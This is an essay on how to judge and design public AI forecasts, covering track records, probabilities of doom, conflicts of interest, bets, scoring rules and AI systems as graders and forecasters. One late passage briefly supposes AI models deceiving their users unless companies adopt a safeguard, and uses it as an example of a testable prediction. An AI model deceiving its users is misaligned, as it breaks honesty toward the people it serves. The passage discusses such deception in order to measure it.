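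A forecaster's experience at a leading AI laboratory is some evidence in favour of their forecast, because they may have seen results that outsiders haven't. Knowledge of the mechanism also helped Tetlock's specialists to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons. But laboratory staff share colleagues, assumptions and a belief that their work matters, so agreement among several former employees may be little more informative than the opinion of one. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it, but these methods are probably less independent than they look, since the people behind each can read the others' results.

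The AI Futures Project gave itself a grade of 65% in February 2026, but in November its new forecast of superhuman AI within about a year still made news as far away as China. The low grade evidently didn't end the group's influence. It may even have increased it, by showing that the group was honest or that a scenario many people had called absurd was roughly on course. But such a forecast would have made news whatever the earlier grades had been, so the coverage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

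There is even less evidence about the other cases. Nobody seems to have measured how the *State of AI Report*'s grades affected its readership, or whether readers of *Situational Awareness* saw any of its scorecards. The AI Digest forecasters were mostly unknown, so they had little authority to lose. The AI Impacts surveys remained influential after their main forecast moved by 13 years, but researchers who changed their forecasts after ChatGPT haven't necessarily discredited themselves. Hinton's warnings about AI risk became much more influential after 2021, by which time his forecast about radiologists had failed. He was famous for his research, and people may have thought the old mistake irrelevant or never heard of it.

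### Probabilities of doom

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check than timelines. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing something as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Three-quarters of the AI Digest forecasters put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%. Many people who give such a number, often called a "p(doom)", don't specify a date or define doom. Even if they did, a single outcome would hardly show whose number was better.

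Estimates of extinction risk from AI can still be useful. People can use them to convey how worried they are, and a government might reasonably act on a 5% risk even if the figure is very rough. But these estimates look like the probabilities given by a weather forecaster, who has learned from thousands of resolved forecasts, and people may give them similar authority. A researcher's knowledge of how AI works is relevant, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to accurate probabilities of extinction.

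The AI Digest survey included questions about smaller risks that would resolve within a year. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping to make weapons such as biological ones, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Three questions are very few, but the result gives no reason to think these forecasters were especially good at judging risk.

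The fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. OpenAI both created the risk and controlled the scale for measuring it, so its administrative decisions could settle or cancel a forecast about danger.

### Money and self-fulfilling forecasts

Many AI forecasters can profit from being believed. Company leaders need money for enormous data centres, and promising human-level AI in two years gives investors a good reason to invest now. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after his essay. Air Street Capital, which publishes the *State of AI Report*, invests in AI companies. Critics also have books and lectures to sell, and organisations that warn about AI risk depend on donors who worry about it.

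An interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong, and Todd found that company leaders had been closer to the truth than most people with less to gain. But an interest is a reason to check the forecaster's record and to be careful with evidence that only an interested company can supply. The report by Sarma and colleagues recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Complete independence has become difficult, even for that report. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, with people directing, checking and revising the text.

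Forecasts can also change how fast AI develops. If investors believe that AGI is near, they pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring it nearer, much as belief in Moore's law sustained investment in smaller chips. A warning can have the opposite effect if it persuades governments to slow development. Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly "shape expectations and investment in AI", but they don't measure by how much. The effect would be hard to measure because the same results impress both forecasters and investors.

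The US vice president, J. D. Vance, mentioned in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Its writers wanted readers to think about steering towards a safer future, but a reader who already believed in a race with China could have taken the scenario as a reason to hurry. No one has shown which effect was larger.

Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they intervene. If she expects her warning to bring the chance of intervention to 50%, her overall forecast is 40%. But a government that hears 40% may underestimate the risk of doing nothing and decide not to intervene. She could avoid this by publishing the 60% and 20% forecasts separately, each with its condition.

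The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, though the same article calls for one. If governments or companies stop developing AI for two years and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, and the warning may have succeeded. If they only delay a few models by three months, the forecasters and their critics could argue for years about whether the slowdown was "substantial".

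## How to design public AI forecasts that can earn trust

The AI Futures Project could have prevented arguments about what counts as a "substantial" slowdown by adding a one-sentence definition, such as a law that stops every leading company from training a larger model for six months. But a definition doesn't stop people from forgetting forecasts, or from believing them because of where the forecaster used to work. Those problems need other remedies, some of them expensive.

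### Dates, probabilities and resolution criteria

Forecasts with dates and probabilities can be quite reliable, at least over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

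Good resolution criteria take work. Metaculus puts a lot of human effort into its questions, yet has historically had to annul about 8% of them, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

Another problem is that AI forecasts often rely on benchmarks that soon stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues say that within two years of a leading benchmark's release, the best models often score too close to the top to be distinguished. Companies can also influence the results. In 2025 the version of a model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it had released. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a score.

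A forecast that uses a benchmark should say who will run the test, which version of the model counts, and who will decide the question if the test no longer exists. These details make the forecast longer and duller, and make it partly about a test instead of what AI can do. A newspaper can print a short version and link to the rules.

### An archive and a fixed grading day

To prevent selective memory, forecasters should keep every version of a forecast online, with its date and original wording. They should also decide in advance when to grade it. Otherwise, many forecasts can go ungraded. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* has collected 14,035 predictions from Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, and graded 5,807 of them.

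| Year the prediction was about | Came true | Partly true | Did not come true | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 299 | 98 | 314 | 4 |
| 2029 | 162 | 0 | 7 | 3,876 |

Of the graded predictions for 2025, 42% came true. For 2029 the figure is 96%, but only because a prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true early and can rarely fail early. Leaving out the 2029 predictions lowers the site's overall hit rate only from 41% to 39%. Grading predictions before their deadlines would inflate the hit rate much more for someone who forecasts mainly decades ahead.

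The solution is to grade forecasts in a batch after the deadline. The AI Digest survey already works this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed all the forecasts for 2025 once the year was over. For long-range forecasts, grading every five years would be enough, as long as the forecaster doesn't count any forecast before it is due.

An archive also has to include successes. According to its *Methodology & scope*, Boys Who Cried AI closes an entry when events have proved the forecaster wrong or the forecaster has retracted the claim. Its closed entries can show that experts have made foolish predictions about AI, but not how often experts are wrong.

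### Outside graders, baselines and disclosed interests

The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, so readers have to trust its writers to be fair. An outside grader solves that problem but may choose which forecasts to grade. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, looks for the loudest ones. It would be better for the forecaster to publish a complete list in advance and for someone else to grade all of it.

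The grader also needs a baseline to account for easy questions. The Prediction Archive, a public database that uses AI to track tens of thousands of predictions, ranks people by their Wilson score, a cautious estimate of hit rate that gives more credit for a longer record. In its usual form, 80 hits out of 100 give a score of about 71%, while 9 out of 10 give only about 60%. In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) reports his surprise at being the highest-ranked individual and advises readers to treat the numbers with caution, partly because the AI sometimes seems to count remarks about current events as predictions. The Wilson score corrects for short records but not for easy questions, so someone could rank highly by making hundreds of safe predictions.

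For most questions about AI progress, the obvious baseline is the recent trend. Forecasters should calculate it on the day they publish, because anyone who chooses a baseline afterwards can pick one that is easy to beat.

Forecasters can easily disclose their interests, but readers still won't know how much to discount a forecast. Independent checks are more useful. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of AI timelines, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. They recommend having outside teams look for flaws in these models. Such a team might have found the error in the graph that Kokotajlo and colleagues published with *AI 2027*. Independent checkers may be hard to find, though, because forecasters and people at AI laboratories often belong to the same social networks.

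None of this removes the effect of status, but even the professionals in Önkal's experiment gave some weight to a forecaster's track record, which is a reason to print it next to their name.

### Bets

Some forecasters care more about attention than accuracy, and a bet gives them a reason to be accurate. It also forces both sides to agree on what they are betting about. But one bet proves little, as the one between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon showed.

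Bets work badly for distant events and hardly at all for human extinction, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. An optimist could instead pay a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist would repay it with a bonus in 2100 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the risk at 3% should agree to repay up to $103.09, and an optimist who puts it at 0.38% should want at least $100.38. An eightfold difference in their risk estimates therefore changes the repayment by less than $3. At 4% interest, $100 would grow to about $1,800 by 2100, so a tiny disagreement about interest rates would affect the repayment more than the disagreement about extinction.

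Tetlock and colleagues propose bets in which rival schools of thought risk their reputations instead of money. Each side must first explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. They then design a study together and state in advance how likely they think each result is, and how far it would change their minds. In one example, sceptics of long-range forecasting say there is a 10% chance that a study will find experts have a clear advantage more than 25 years ahead, while their opponents say 50%. An undecided reader should become 83% confident in the opponents if the study finds the advantage, and 64% confident in the sceptics if it doesn't.

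Reviewers would then grade each side on its willingness to accept unwelcome results and on whether it proposed new ideas that others could test. Tetlock and colleagues admit the grades would be subjective, but expect the worst offenders to stand out. They illustrate the method with imagined arguments about their own data, so it remains a proposal. It also needs well-known people to take part, even though they have the most to lose.

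For catastrophes that leave survivors, Tetlock and colleagues recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more for dismissing an event that then happens. Suppose one forecaster gave a deadly pandemic a 0.1% chance and another gave it 3%. Lower is better on both scores. If the pandemic happens, their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.941, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 3.5. However, under logarithmic scoring one surprise can outweigh decades of good forecasts, and anyone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty.

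### Rewriting a vague forecast

Suppose a technology executive says, "AI will transform the economy within a few years." To score this forecast, someone has to specify which economy, how much change and how many years. One scorable version is that American workers will produce at least 30% more per hour in 2031 than in 2026. That would require growth of about 5.4% a year. At the long-run rate of about 2% a year, the increase would be about 10%.

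Nobody can score that version before 2032, so readers need earlier signs. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it changes society, since these may happen at very different times. The table has one question about each. In this example, a reader starts by giving the executive's claim a 20% chance. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

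| Question | Chance of "yes" if the claim is true | Chance of "yes" if it is false | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will a named independent evaluator report that a public model can complete at least half of a set of software projects that take a skilled person four weeks? | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| In December 2028, will the share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI be at least double the share in December 2026? | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
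| Will American output per hour grow by at least 4% in 2028, according to the first full-year official figure? | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

For the productivity question, the reader starts with odds of 1 to 4. A "yes" is ten times as likely if the claim is true (50% against 5%), so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. A "no" on the software question would almost rule the claim out, but a "yes" would add little, because AI could become very good at programming without transforming the economy by 2031.

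Multiplying all three results together would wrongly treat them as independent. An economy that grows that fast because of AI probably has capable models and many firms using them, so the productivity result already includes much of the information in the other two.

Slow adoption makes the productivity question harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues describe the theory that businesses must spend years reorganising before a new technology shows up in productivity figures. Electricity took decades to show up. A defender of the claim could therefore say that productivity might look normal in 2028 even if a transformation is coming. If she gives a "yes" only a 10% chance even with a transformation coming, a "no" lowers her belief only from 20% to 19%. This position is legitimate, but she has to state it before the figures come out, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim of transformation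 "within a few years".

The questions leave out much of the executive's claim. They cover only one country and don't measure who gains or who loses their job. Official statistics may miss improvements in free services. A boom would count as a "yes" on the productivity question even if AI didn't cause it. The executive might also have meant something else, such as a transformation of the software industry. The rewriter should therefore ask the executive to approve the questions or suggest better ones. If the executive does neither, readers can still use the questions to see what to expect if the claim is true in the sense most of them probably understood.

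### Scenarios and scores

Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for a range of AI futures rather than plan around a particular date for AGI, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They favour measures that would help in many of those futures, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test models. They would base security policy on what AI can already do in tests, and policies on jobs mostly on changes in the labour market.

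Their report is less clear about what should make a government change course. Its summary calls for explicit triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against trip wires that automatically set off a response, because the significance of a threshold is hard to judge in advance, and adds that AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without a dramatic change in policy. But if a trigger has no consequences, officials can explain it away when it is met. A reasonable compromise would be to have each trigger oblige an agency to publish a new assessment by a fixed date, without committing it to a particular policy.

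Even people who use forecasts mainly to prepare need probabilities to decide how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that without probabilities, the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. This need makes preparation more compatible than it seems with the aim of Tetlock and colleagues, who want forecasts that can show which school of thought is right.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in one scenario. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5% chance of happening. If one school says 10% and another says 40%, both should support it, so planners don't need to settle who is right. If the precaution costs $5 billion, it is worth buying only above 25%, and the disagreement matters. Planners could therefore use scenarios to find the important decisions, and arrange bets between the schools only when resolving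 their disagreement would change a decision.

Sarma and colleagues recommend holding regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. They cite an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

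The combination fails if the schools agree about the next two years and disagree only about later years, as largely happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Planners would then have to choose precautions that make sense under either view.

### AI as a grader and forecaster

AI has made keeping records much less work. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues, who work for Dan Schwarz's forecasting company, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about current affairs. In January 2026, they had other agents search the web for the answers. An expert rechecked 100 of these and found four mistakes, so the team estimates an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. Even with help from AI, the expert took 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

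The agents tended to have trouble with information that is only available by searching a database, and with obscure events that might not have made the news. When asked whether the US government would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list, some agents found no reports and wrongly assumed it hadn't happened. They also tended not to declare questions void. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be void, but the AI system had voided only one of those.

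These weaknesses matter for forecasts about AI because important events can happen inside companies without public announcement. Even random grading errors make skill harder to see. In the example where Ann correctly says 70% and Ben says 60%, grading a random 5% of the questions wrongly would shrink her average lead from 0.01 to 0.006.

Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the grades and every question on which the AI graders disagree. They should also publish the predictions' original wording. When *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* proposed automating Arb's method of scoring old predictions, one reader asked for the original wording of every prediction, or at least of a large random sample.

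AI can also make the forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts used in the comparison date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges the age of the data. A newer comparison, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), reports a similar result. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

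Cheap AI forecasts could supply the baseline that many public forecasts lack. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, but a newspaper could easily print such a figure beside a pundit's forecast. It would have to obtain the figure on the same day as the pundit's forecast, since *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that tests on past events are unreliable because a model may already have been exposed to the outcome, and models are bad at setting aside information they have.

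AI forecasters are less reliable about AI itself. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published its solution to one. A forecaster can therefore beat an AI baseline on questions about AI progress without forecasting very well. There is also little evidence about how AI systems perform on long-range questions or unprecedented events.

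### Easy questions, averted disasters and silence

Scoring could push forecasters toward easy questions, but scoring them against a baseline removes most of the benefit of choosing those. Tetlock and colleagues suggest letting rival schools of thought choose tough but fair questions for each other. Organisers could also score a skipped question as if the forecaster had given the baseline answer, so that nobody gains by skipping hard questions. This rule works only in a tournament, since a columnist can still choose what to write about.

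Scoring might also penalize warnings that people heeded. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance and persuades a government to prevent it, the forecast was very useful but gets a bad score, a Brier penalty of 0.36. The penalty for a 5% forecast would be only 0.0025, though the audience may still remember a false alarm.

It would also help to forecast separately what happens if governments act and what happens if they don't, but only one of the two forecasts can resolve. If governments act, nobody will find out whether the 60% forecast for the other case was right, so the forecaster shouldn't get credit for it.

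Comparing cases where people acted with cases where they didn't may not help, because people often act when the danger is already high. Alexander gives the similar example of a bad economy, which can help the opposition win an election and then continue, making it look as though the opposition caused it. To study how well AI systems handle this problem, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

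Researchers can't rerun history to check a warning, but they can test parts of it. Someone who expects AI models to deceive their users unless companies adopt a certain safeguard can predict how often a model will deceive users with and without the safeguard, and other people can then test both predictions. Climate scientists do something similar when they score a model's response to greenhouse gases separately from its assumptions about emissions. Testing the AI predictions wouldn't show whether the deception would have led to a catastrophe.

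The most serious objection to scoring is that it could silence people who notice an unprecedented danger. A scientist may have good reasons to worry but no sensible way to choose between a probability of 1% and one of 20%, and may say nothing for fear that critics will quote the number for years. Logarithmic scores would make this worse. Anonymous forecasts, like those in Tetlock's 25-year study, would help, but then the forecaster can't earn a reputation.

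Scientists should therefore be free to give warnings without a number, as long as they say what evidence would make them more or less worried. Readers can judge such a warning by its arguments. If the danger later proves real, the scientist deserves credit for raising it, but the warning shouldn't count toward a hit rate, because nobody would have counted it as a miss if the danger hadn't appeared.

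### A checklist for readers

A reader who comes across an AI forecast from someone with no track record can still do the following:

- Write down what would have to happen, and by when, for the forecast to be wrong. If nothing would, treat it as an opinion.
- Look for a probability. "Could" doesn't count as one.
- Search for the forecaster's earlier dates, and see whether they admit which ones have passed.
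- Compare the forecast with what would happen if the recent trend simply continued.
- Find out what the forecaster gains if people believe it.
- Ask what should happen within the next year or two if the forecast is right, and make a note to check.
- Consider whether you would act differently if the chance were 5% or 50%. If not, you don't need to decide whom to believe.
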